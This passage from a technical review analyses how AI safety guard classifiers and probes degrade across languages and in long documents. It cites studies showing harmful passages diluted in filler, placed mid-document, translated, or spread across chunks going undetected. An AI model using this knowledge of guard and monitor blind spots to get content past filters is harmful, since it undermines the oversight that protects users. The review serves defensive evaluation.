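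### Separating language from setting

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varied language and setting independently. It tested chat models, not guards, on 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety. For the 670 requests that mention particular places or institutions, native Korean speakers helped prepare four versions: English or Korean, each with an American or a Korean setting.

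The models generally produced less harmful content in Korean than in English. In some models, the Korean setting partly cancelled that reduction, so a test made only of translated items would have overstated how safe those models are with Korean requests about Korean matters. When the researchers removed the elaborate framing and asked directly, the reduction became small for closed models, and open models produced more harmful content in Korean than in English.

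Tasawong and colleagues provide similar evidence on guards. Besides the translated items described earlier, their Southeast Asian benchmark has prompts that native speakers wrote in both English and their own language, so each native-language prompt has an English version to compare it with. A third set contains requests for content that promotes things people shouldn't do in a given country. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, with English first and the average for the Southeast Asian languages second.

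| Guard | Translated items | Natively written items | Local taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.3 / 95.7 | 56.7 / 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 / 84.6 | 94.6 / 84.7 | 46.0 / 32.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 / 83.2 | 97.2 / 95.3 | 52.2 / 55.7 |

Across all 20 models in the benchmark, moving from English to a Southeast Asian language lowered scores by between 5 and 6 points on average, whichever set the items came from. The subject of the items made a much bigger difference. In English, Llama Guard 3 scored 97.3 on the natively written items and 56.7 on the taboos. Some of that drop occurs because this measure falls when harmful items are rarer, and the taboo set has many "sensitive" requests that count as safe. Even so, these guards found the natively written prompts easier than the translated ones, so native items aren't automatically harder.

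The labels are also less certain for local subjects, because the labellers disagreed more on the taboo set than on generic topics. Some called criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others unsafe. Tasawong and colleagues note that insulting the family has legal consequences in Thailand, while criticising it is legal but strikes some people as inappropriate.

### How researchers built PolyGuardPrompts and LinguaSafe

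Several of the scores in earlier sections come from PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language collection built by translation. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, had GPT-4o translate the 1,725 English prompt-and-response pairs in the WildGuard test set into 16 other languages, giving 29,325 items across the 17 languages. They then copied each English label to all 16 translations.

Three reviewers per item checked 50 translated items in each language and gave them an average score of 81 out of 100. Only about half of these items came from the test set, PolyGuardPrompts. The rest came from the training data, which different software had translated, so the 81 isn't a score for PolyGuardPrompts alone.

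The reviewers also labelled the English and translated versions as harmful or safe. Kumar and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between reviewers was only 0.46, so they often differed on what counts as harmful. The majority labels for the English and translated versions had an agreement of 0.94, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that translation preserved the original intent. That's a fair reading, although the same people labelled both versions of each item, which probably raised the agreement between the two labels.

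Their training experiments suggest that translated text and natural text aren't interchangeable. On PolyGuardPrompts, a guard trained only on translated data had an F1 of 85, while the same model trained only on real multilingual conversations scored 65. But on a separate group of mostly toxic-comment collections, the guard trained on real conversations had slightly higher recall (82% against 80%). The real conversations also covered different subjects, with far more sexual content, so the wording isn't the only possible cause.

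*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu et al., 2025) combines 45,000 native, translated and adapted items in 12 languages. The native items were gathered from forums and social media, and two guard models, one of them Llama Guard 3, were used to pick out the harmful ones. Harmful posts that both guards missed were therefore probably left out of the test. A bypass rate measured on these items would understate how often harmful posts get past those two guards, and perhaps past others trained in a similar way.

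For the adapted items, a translation service or language model wrote a first version. A language model then listed the errors, scored how well the version served the purpose of the test, and rewrote it if the score was too low. People reviewed the results. In samples the researchers checked, 71% of Bengali items and 36% of Malay items had errors after plain machine translation, compared with 12% and 3% after the full process.

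The instructions for adapting items let translators make a request more harmful but not less. This was meant to stop them from softening the requests, but it means a Bengali item may be harsher than its English original. A guard could catch more of the Bengali items simply because they are harsher.

### A model that separates the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to measure these causes separately. Their study tests whether chat models refuse harmful requests. It doesn't test guard classifiers, so none of its figures is a bypass rate. (This is a different Zhang from the lead author of the image experiment.)

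The researchers used item response theory, a method developed for exams. A pupil's mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the questions, and the method estimates the two separately from many pupils' answers. Here the chat model is the pupil, the harmful request is the question, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response from model *j* to prompt *i* in language *L* is

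$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The factor *α* measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The table explains the other terms using invented values for one model, with *α* set to 1.

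| Term | English | Swahili, typical prompt | Swahili, prompt with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *θ*, the model's robustness | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| *δ*, the model's extra robustness in this language | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *β*, the prompt's hardness in English | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *γ*, the language's general difficulty | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *τ*, the gap specific to this prompt and language | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Robustness minus difficulty | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
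| Probability of a safe response | 82% | 75% | 50% |

English is the reference language, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero there by definition. In this example, the general difficulty of Swahili lowers the probability of a safe response by 7 points, and the prompt-specific gap lowers it by another 25. A plain success rate would show only the combined fall of 32 points. If the model's *δ* in Swahili were 1 instead of 0, its probability of a safe response to the typical prompt would be 89%, which is higher than in English.

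The equation can't separate *γ* from *τ* without a further assumption. If every prompt became harder by 1 in Swahili, a *γ* of 1 with no gaps would fit the data as well as a *γ* of 0 with a gap of 1 on every prompt. Researchers therefore need anchor items, which are prompts assumed to have no gap. Any change in the anchors' difficulty then measures the general difficulty of the language, and a prompt whose difficulty changes more or less than the anchors' has a gap.

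Zhang and colleagues chose 40 of 315 prompts as anchors. They left out prompts that nearly every model refused or nearly every model answered, then kept those whose statistical behaviour differed least between English and the other languages. In the equation, the anchors can still differ very slightly between languages, and a further assumption keeps the differences for most other prompts near zero unless the data strongly support larger ones.

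This method may be circular, since picking anchors requires some idea of which prompts have gaps. The researchers therefore tested it on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had gaps. When half the prompts had gaps, with sizes and directions like those in the real data, 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong, compared with 50% for a random choice. When half the prompts had gaps that all made them harder, 60% of the anchors were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. Mistranslations that mostly shift difficulty in one direction could produce the second case, so the estimates of *γ* and *τ* are less secure than the raw success rates.

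### English was sometimes the least safe language

The prompts came from MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in ten languages. The 61 "configurations" come from running 16 chat models at up to four levels of randomness. The models are from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, and most are small or fast versions. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million answers in total.

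English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. If each model is counted once, at its standard setting, the figure is 6 of 16. The difference was clearest for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which fits earlier studies suggesting that refusals weaken in languages with little training data.

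The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, another translated collection, and again found 22 configurations that were least safe in English, this time out of 53. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to MultiJail. But eight fewer Grok configurations showed it and eight GPT configurations now did, so a family that is least safe in English on one set of prompts may not be on another.

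A model might also seem safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the request. Zhang and colleagues had another AI model check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, which it found in about 2% of those in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Excluding these answers raised the unsafe share in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English.

That check treats any refusal of a harmful request as a sign that the model understood it, so it can't detect a model that refuses because the language itself looks suspicious. Detecting that would require harmless prompts. Ning and colleagues included some and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less vulnerable in Arabic and Thai than in English, but also unusually likely to treat harmless prompts in those languages as dangerous. Some of the English reversal could have the same cause.

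### Bad translations are rare but do a lot of damage

Translation quality had a correlation of around −0.10 with the prompt-specific gaps, so it explained only about 1% of their variation. The relationship was even weaker when native speakers rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions.

Most of the translations were good enough, so translation quality couldn't account for much of the overall variation. But of the 945 versions that native speakers read, they rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. Six of these were severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme gaps. In one Bengali prompt, illegal drugs had become medicines. In another, a request about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up. The test can wrongly record a helpful answer to a mistranslated question like these as a safety failure.

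The car prompt also had very large gaps in Thai, Swahili, Javanese and Korean, and its Thai version isn't among the six mistranslations. Even a faithful translation can lose something, perhaps because the English slang is more strongly associated with crime than a plain description in another language. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme gaps involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to American Social Security numbers. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a plausible cause of some outliers, and 30 prompts can't support a much stronger claim.

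### Judges can be less accurate in some languages

GPT-5.2 classified the 1.9 million answers as safe or harmful. If it never labelled a safe answer harmful but detected 95% of harmful answers in English and only 75% in Javanese, English would appear less safe even if the true rate of harmful answers were the same in both languages.

Two of the paper's authors checked the judge on 300 answers, 30 per language, and agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdict in 93% and 97% of cases. Because most answers are safe, even an unreliable judge would often agree with them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. Averaged over the two evaluators, kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.80 in Thai, 0.74 in Javanese and 0.73 in both Bengali and Chinese.

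With 30 answers per language, those differences could easily be chance. If a person calls three of the 30 unsafe and the judge calls only two of those three unsafe, that one disagreement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.78. The perfect scores in Arabic, Korean and Swahili are also somewhat suspect, because the checks in those languages relied on Google Translate. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, where agreement was lower, and they may have noticed things that are lost in machine translation.

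A larger comparison between GPT-5.2 and two other AI judges covered 9,450 answers. The three judges disagreed on 16% of the Javanese answers and 9.5% of the English ones, so the verdicts are probably least reliable in Javanese. AI judges can also make the same mistakes, which comparing them won't reveal. Still, for judge error alone to explain Grok's results, the judge would have to miss nearly half of the unsafe Bengali answers it would have recognised in English. The researchers also read 300 examples from the configurations that were least safe in English and found the verdicts correct.

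### Consequences for guard tests

A guard test needs a correct label for every item, even though it doesn't need a judge of the main model's answers. Labels copied from English can be wrong if translation changes an item's meaning. Suppose a guard misses 5% of harmful requests in both English and Bengali, and 4% of the Bengali items have lost their harmful meaning in translation. If the guard correctly labels all of those items safe, the test still counts them as misses. The measured bypass rate in Bengali is then 0.96 × 5% + 4% = 8.8%, with the extra 3.8 points due entirely to translation errors.

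The guard scores in the previous section mostly suggest that guards are less safe outside English, and the study by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show the opposite. But an operator can't assume that a guard's bypass rate will be higher in every other language than in English. ShieldGemma scored slightly higher in Southeast Asian languages than in English on the local taboos. *HaloGuard 1.0* also warns that unbalanced training data can teach a guard to associate a language or script with harm. Such a guard could have a low bypass rate in that language only because it flags harmless messages too.

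Someone needs to repeat the item-response study on guard classifiers. This would be easier in some ways, because a guard with fixed settings gives nearly the same verdict every time and wouldn't need ten runs per item. The test would have to include matched harmless items, so that a guard that flags more of everything in a language doesn't appear better at detecting harm. Native speakers would also have to label each version without seeing the English. Finding enough guards could be the hardest part, because running one guard at four thresholds would produce four configurations that share most of their mistakes.

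## Long documents

A guard that catches a threat in a two-line message may miss the same threat on page 40 of a report. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how often this happens. They took short passages that earlier researchers had labelled safe or unsafe, placed each one in a longer neutral text, and checked whether guards still gave the right verdict. Researchers call this a needle-in-a-haystack test, with the passage as the needle and the neutral text, or filler, as the haystack.

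The passages came from 17 public collections, with average request lengths ranging from 8 to 182 words. The filler came from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia also covers wars and poisons, so the researchers ran several guards over every chunk of filler and discarded any chunk that at least one guard flagged. They then built inputs of eight lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words (about 66 pages), with the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. At each length, 2,200 inputs had an unsafe passage and 1,600 had a safe one.

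The study tested 13 guards in 15 configurations, because two of the guards have both a strict and a loose mode. The table gives unsafe recall for seven of the configurations.

| Guard | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | False positive rate at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 22.2% |
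| Qwen3Guard, strict | 87.9% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 4.8% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 15.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean of all 15 | 73.1% | 60.8% | 43.8% | 31.2% | 23.0% | 12.0% |

Mean recall fell by 50 points, so the mean bypass rate rose from 27% to 77%. WildGuard caught 1,900 of the 2,200 unsafe passages in the shortest inputs but only two in the longest. ShieldGemma labelled every long input safe.

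The ranking also changed. WildGuard had the fourth-highest recall at 256 words and the second-lowest at 32,768, while gpt-oss-safeguard rose from sixth place to first. An operator who chose WildGuard over gpt-oss-safeguard for its score on short text would have picked a far worse guard for reports.

Much of the drop in performance occurs at fairly short lengths. Llama Guard 3 lost 28 points as inputs grew from 256 to 1,024 words, or from half a page to two pages, so even a long email is enough to reduce its performance.

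Chen and colleagues describe the fall as monotonic, which is true of the average but not of every guard. Nemotron Guard V2 performed worst at 4,096 words and then recovered 8 points. Its successor and Llama Guard 4 also improved slightly between the two longest inputs in the table.

### Unreadable replies

At 32,768 words, software could no longer extract a label from 40% of WildGuard's replies, 36% of Nemotron Guard V3's, 7% of Nemotron Guard V2's and 6.5% of gpt-oss-safeguard's. Chen and colleagues counted each unreadable reply as a miss if the passage was unsafe and as a false alarm if it was safe.

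A real system is unlikely to behave that way, because it can't know which inputs are unsafe and has to treat all unreadable replies alike. WildGuard's published figures at 32,768 words, a 43% false positive rate and 0.1% recall, combine the worse result from each of two policies. If the system blocks inputs that get unreadable replies, the false positive rate is 43%, but recall is at least 37%, because WildGuard gave 1,509 unreadable replies and at most 689 of them can have been for harmless inputs. If the system lets those inputs through, recall is 0.1%, but the false positive rate is probably much lower than 43%.

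Whether a system blocks inputs when gpt-oss-safeguard's reply is unreadable could matter nearly as much as the length of the document. If all the unreadable replies were for unsafe inputs, a system that blocked those inputs would catch 80% of unsafe inputs at the greatest length, only 4 percentage points less than at 256 words.

The other 11 configurations gave almost no unreadable replies, so such replies don't explain the average fall. All 11 also raised fewer false alarms on the longest inputs than on the shortest, which means they had become more likely to label any input safe.

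### Dilution or length

The needle share is the fraction of an input that the unsafe passage takes up. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word input and 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. As the input grows, the needle share falls, so either the added length or the lower share could cause the misses. Dilution is the loss of detection caused by the lower share alone.

To separate the two, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs in which the unsafe passage repeats until it fills the text. These inputs grow just as long, but the needle share stays at 100%.

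| Input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in neutral filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 51 points |
| Passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 18 points |

(These means differ slightly from those in the first table because they leave out the two loose modes.)

Length without dilution accounted for a drop of 18 points, so dilution seems to account for most of the remaining 33. This split is probably less exact than it looks, because a repeated passage gives the guard hundreds of chances to detect it, including at the start and end of the text, where guards do best. Those extra chances may offset some of the effect of length, in which case length accounts for more than 18 points.

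Chen and colleagues also grouped the ordinary inputs by needle share. When the passage took up at least half the text, the guards caught 73.7% of unsafe requests and 83.5% of unsafe answers. When it took up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. This fits the same explanation but is weaker evidence for it because the inputs with the smallest needle shares are also the longest.

### From attention to score to verdict

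The researchers looked inside six of the guards to find out how dilution changes a verdict. A language model processes each token by drawing on the tokens before it, and attention weights set how much it draws on each. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on filler is unavailable to the unsafe passage.

The weights that matter most here are those at the last position in the input, just before the guard generates its verdict. As inputs grew 128-fold, from 256 to 32,768 words, the total weight on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. This drop was much smaller than the growth in input length, so the guards still gave the passage far more weight per word than the filler.

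A guard's score depends on the margin, which is its raw number for "unsafe" minus its raw number for "safe". A margin of zero gives a probability of 50%, and below zero the verdict is "safe". In all six guards, the margins on unsafe inputs shrank as filler accumulated, and many fell below zero. With the repeated passage, attention to the unsafe text didn't fall and the margins showed no consistent decline.

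Attention, the margin and recall all change with length, so they would correlate even if none affected the others. Chen and colleagues therefore removed the effect of length statistically, using 48 data points (six guards at eight lengths). Attention still correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin with recall at 0.83. They say this is consistent with a causal chain but doesn't prove one, because something they didn't measure could drive all three.

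Two interventions provide more direct evidence. In the first, researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage from the guards on inputs of 8,192 words or more, which raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the guards saw only an equal amount of filler instead, they still flagged 24.0% of the inputs. Those flags can't reflect any harm in the text because the unsafe passage was hidden, so some of the 47.8% may also have been correct by chance.

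The second intervention increased the attention that a few parts of the guard gave to the unsafe passage. An eightfold increase raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen parts did not help. Attention evidently affects the verdict, but this adjustment recovered only a small part of the loss.

### Other filler, and where the passage sits

Wikipedia articles differ from most of what people send to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 800 of the passages and three other kinds of filler: real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia. The mean unsafe recall of the six guards was:

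| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 words | 8,192 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 57.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese text | 71.7% | 51.0% | 44.3% | 38.7% |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points, so the problem isn't limited to English encyclopedia articles. The differences between the rows are less certain, since each figure is based on about 50 unsafe passages. Guards may also be more likely to flag text that contains code, harmful or not, and the study gives no false positive rates by type of filler. The Chinese row tests a change of filler, not how well guards judge harmful text in Chinese.

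Harmful passages were easier to catch at the start or end of an input than in the middle. For requests, the difference grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For answers, passages at the start were easiest to catch at every length. *Safety Reconstructed* found that several older guards did worse when the decisive phrase came early, so the effect probably varies with the guard and the format of the input. A test that always puts the harmful text at the end, where a user's question often comes, would overstate how well many guards perform.

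*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on inputs lengthened by retrieval-augmented generation, a common method in which a system looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the input before the main model answers. The researchers gave 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five related Wikipedia passages added to each, to three Llama Guards and two general-purpose OpenAI models acting as guards. With the passages added, the verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and the bypass rate rose by 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of the requests.

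Most of the change came with the first document, and going from one to ten added little. She and colleagues conclude that length is unlikely to be the main cause, which agrees with *LongGuard*. Their result fits the dilution account less well, because nine more documents dilute the request much further. The first document may account for most of the dilution, since adding a single 170-word document to a 15-word request already cuts the needle share from 100% to 8%. Ten such documents total only about 1,700 words, near the short end of the range Chen and colleagues tested.

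She and colleagues also added documents to 1,569 harmless requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, and the guards raised fewer false alarms. Harmless text seems to make guards more likely to judge a request safe, whether or not it is. A long-document test without harmless requests would miss the drop in false alarms.

### Averages and maximums in Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind had the same problem with a different kind of classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal states as input instead of its text. Probes take very little compute to run because the main model computes those states anyway. The researchers wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and trained most of their probes only on short inputs.

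The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages the scores. Suppose that each token of a harmful passage scores +4, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above zero. A passage of 100 tokens among 100 harmless ones gives

$$\frac{100 \times 4 + 100 \times (-1)}{200} = 1.5$$

and the probe flags it. Among 9,900 harmless tokens, the same passage gives

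$$\frac{100 \times 4 + 9{,}900 \times (-1)}{10{,}000} = -0.95$$

and the probe labels it safe. The average reaches zero once the needle share drops to 20%. The highest single score is 4 in both cases, so a probe that uses the maximum would flag both. The weakness of the maximum is that one stray high score among thousands of harmless tokens is enough to cause a false alarm.

The researchers built long test inputs by adding whole collections of public code to short requests. The ordinary inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, about 20 times as long as the longest inputs in *LongGuard*. In the harmful inputs, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

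| Classifier | How it combines token scores | Short harmful requests missed | Long harmful inputs missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Same probe, maximum in use | Maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling probe | Highest average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
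| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | Weighted average | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for a verdict | None | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked for a verdict | None | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The seven classifiers' miss rates lie within 6 percentage points of each other on short requests but range from 0% to 99% on long inputs. The linear probe's developers could not have predicted this spread from its 13.7% miss rate on short requests.

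The rolling probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further work, is a compromise between the average and the maximum. Its ten-token window is short enough to limit dilution and long enough to smooth out a single odd score. Training on long inputs can also reduce misses. It cut the attention probe's misses from 88% to 1%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs.

Even the better figures depend on the threshold, which the researchers set by counting a missed harmful input as one tenth as serious as a false alarm on ordinary traffic. An earlier version of the study used one fiftieth. With that weighting, the rolling probe missed 10.0% of the long harmful inputs instead of 3.0%, and flagged 0.4% of the ordinary ones instead of 1.2%.

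The long harmful test was also small. Nearly all the published miss rates match a whole number of misses out of 231, so the 3.0% rate probably represents seven misses. A test this small can't separate the rolling probe from Gemini 2.5 Flash with much confidence, but it is large enough to show that averaging fails.

This is useful independent support for *LongGuard* because it comes from a different team that used different classifiers, subject matter and filler. Google was evaluating its own product, but it published results unfavorable to several of its designs, and it says the findings informed the probes it now uses in Gemini.

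### Documents that don't fit

When a document exceeds a guard's context window, the operator can reject it, cut it short or split it.

Truncating a long document creates a coverage gap like the one text-only guards have for images. If a guard with a window of 8,192 tokens receives only the start of the 39,000-token report, it reads about 21% of the text. Its bypass rate for harm in the remaining 79% is 100%, however accurately it classifies the text it reads. If harmful passages were equally likely to appear anywhere in the report, the guard's recall could not exceed about 21%.

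Limits on input length also affect the tests. She and colleagues left Llama Guard 2 out of their trials with eight or more documents because most of the inputs no longer fitted in its context window. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own classifiers, in one part cut every test input to at most 20,000 tokens. Minko and colleagues link their small guards' weaker results on answers partly to the guards' fixed context windows.

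Chen and colleagues give context window limits as one possible reason for the 18-point fall with repeated passages. However, most guards had already lost a good deal of recall by 1,024 words, well within the window of every guard they tested.

### Reading in pieces

Splitting the document addresses both problems. The operator cuts it into pieces, runs the guard on each, and treats the whole document as unsafe if the guard flags any piece. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word document but 20% of a 512-word piece.

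Chen and colleagues tested this on six guards. Splitting the longest inputs into 64 pieces restored recall to its level on short text but caused many more false alarms. The recall in the second row follows from the F1 and false positive rates they reported for the pieces.

| Input and method | Unsafe recall | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 words, read whole | 29% | 16% | 0.13 |
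| 32,768 words, 64 pieces of 512 words | About 79% | 35% | 0.44 |
| 256 words, read whole | 79% | 14% | 0.65 |

The false alarms rise because each piece is another chance to make one. If a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of 64 pieces is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{64} \approx 0.27$$

A guard that is wrong about one piece in 200 would therefore block more than a quarter of harmless long documents. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per document, the operator would need a rate of about 0.016% per piece, or one in 6,400. Errors within a real document are unlikely to be independent. A medical report that triggers the guard once will probably trigger it several times, so fewer documents would have a false alarm than the formula predicts.

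The measured 35% is close to this calculation. Of the 64 pieces, only one or two contain the labelled passage and the rest are filler. If the guards flag the labelled passage about 14% of the time, as they did in short inputs, the 35% total implies a false alarm rate of roughly 0.4% per piece of filler. The rate is probably higher in real use, because Chen and colleagues had already removed any filler that their screening guards flagged, whereas ordinary reports on crime, medicine or computer security haven't been screened.

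Smaller pieces cause more false alarms. When the researchers cut each of the longest inputs into 512 pieces of 64 words, the guards flagged 75% of the harmless inputs. Larger pieces cause fewer false alarms but leave more dilution. Microsoft's limit of 10,000 characters allows pieces of about 1,700 words, and mean recall in the first table had already fallen by 12 points at 1,024 words.

The operator can also raise the threshold for each piece, giving up some recall. This works only if the guard's scores are spread out, so it would do little for the reasoning guard described earlier, whose scores were nearly all zero or one.

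The full method in *LongGuard* first runs the guard on the whole document and keeps any unsafe verdict. Otherwise, it splits the document into pieces of a size chosen for its length. Across all lengths, this raised the six guards' mean F1 from 64.9 to 82.0 and their false positive rate from 17% to 29%. Llama Guard 3's F1 rose from 50.0 to 77.4, while PolyGuard, which had coped fairly well with long inputs, rose only from 80.8 to 82.8. PolyGuard did slightly worse with the method on two further tests, which padded AI models' answers with Wikipedia text.

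The guards processed 1.4 times as many tokens as before on the shortest inputs and 2.9 times as many on the longest. Waiting time could matter more than the number of tokens. Minko and colleagues measured 0.744 seconds per request for WildGuard and 0.019 for one of their own small guards. At those speeds, checking 64 pieces in sequence would take about 48 seconds with WildGuard and 1.2 seconds with the small guard. An operator can process the pieces in parallel, but that requires more hardware.

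Chen and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs less computation, which sharpens the guard's attention so that more of it goes to passages that stand out. Mean F1 rose to 76.4, the false positive rate rose only to 22%, and the guards processed at most 1.8 times as many tokens. The operator needs access to the guard's internal workings, so the method can't be used with commercial filters.

### Harm spread across pieces

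A guard model that reads a long document in pieces can miss harm that no single piece contains. One page might give a woman's name and address, and another, 30 pages later, might list the evenings when she walks home alone. Each page could pass as harmless, but together they could help someone stalk her. Overlapping the pieces would help with a passage split between two of them, but not with pages this far apart.

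*LongGuard* can't measure this loss, because every unsafe passage in it is harmful by itself and most are short enough to fit in one piece. The gains it reports are therefore for the kind of harm that suits the method best.

*Verify with Caution* (2025) provides some evidence from a related task, automatically checking whether a document supports a claim. One checker recognised fewer of the supported claims when it processed documents of more than 500 words in pieces. Checkers with short windows did particularly poorly on claims that connect different parts of a document. Guard models face much the same difficulty when harmful content is scattered across a document, but this result can't be converted into a bypass rate.

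Kramár and colleagues tested synthetic conversations that begin harmlessly and become clearly malicious only over several turns. Their rolling probe missed 26% of these conversations, compared with 9% of short harmful requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the conversations. The probe had an advantage over a guard that reads its input in separate pieces, because the internal states it uses already reflect the earlier turns. But its training set contained only 41 such conversations, which may explain part of its 26% miss rate.

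### Synthetic and natural documents

The main limit of *LongGuard*, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that its documents are synthetic. The long inputs for Gemini's probes are synthetic too. In both, the researchers placed a harmful passage in harmless text written for other purposes, sometimes on a related topic. This let them control length, position and needle share exactly, so they could separate the effects of dilution and length. But a 77% mean bypass rate at 32,768 words describes those constructed inputs, and the rate for real reports could be higher or lower.

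Guards may do better on natural long documents than on passages padded with filler. Chen and colleagues found that recall was about 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the passage than when it was random. A natural document usually stays on its subject for many pages, which might help a guard even more. Harmful text could also make up a much larger share of the document, since someone who writes a harmful manual will probably fill most of it with harmful instructions. Dilution would then matter less than it does for a single harmful paragraph in a long report.

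Natural documents would also test whether a passage's label still holds in context. *LongGuard* keeps a passage's original label wherever the passage appears, which is reasonable when the surrounding text doesn't refer to it. But a threatening letter means something different when a court judgment quotes it, and a guard that classifies the judgment as safe may be right. Harmless paragraphs can also combine into a harmful document. Researchers would therefore need to label each passage and, separately, the whole document.

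Tests on harmless natural documents would be just as valuable, because they would show how often guards flag real contracts, medical records and news archives, which contain alarming words that screened filler lacks. Typical document lengths also matter, and the next section covers them.

People have to read long documents to label them. At 250 words a minute, a 60-page report takes two hours, so having three people label each of 1,000 reports would take 6,000 hours. Researchers could reduce the reading time by having people check only the pages that at least one guard flags, but the test would then leave out the harm that every guard misses.

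## From test results to a real-world bypass rate

To infer a real-world bypass rate from a test result, an operator has to assume that the test items resemble real harmful attempts, that untested kinds of input behave like tested ones, that effects measured one at a time can be added together, and that people don't change what they send because of the guard. Studies rarely state these assumptions. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often report attack success rates without specifying what the rates measure.

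### The overall rate as a weighted sum

If *w<sub>h</sub>* is the share of all harmful attempts that belong to stratum *h*, and *β<sub>h</sub>* is the guard's bypass rate there, the overall bypass rate is

$$\beta = \sum_h w_h \beta_h, \qquad \sum_h w_h = 1$$

For an invented product, the sum might look like this:

| Stratum | Share of harmful attempts | Bypass rate | Contribution to the overall rate |
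|---|---|---|---|
| Short English text | 40% | 5% | 2.00 points |
| Short text in other languages | 25% | 15% | 3.75 points |
| Long text in any language | 15% | 60% | 9.00 points |
| Anything with an image | 20% | 30% | 6.00 points |
| Overall | 100% | | 20.75% |

Long text makes up 15% of the attempts but 43% of the misses.

An operator who has tested the guard only on short English text knows only the first bypass rate. If the rates in the other three rows could be anything from 0% to 100%, the overall rate lies between

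$$0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.62$$

The range from 2% to 62% is 60 points wide because 60% of the attempts fall in untested strata. A larger English test would not narrow it.

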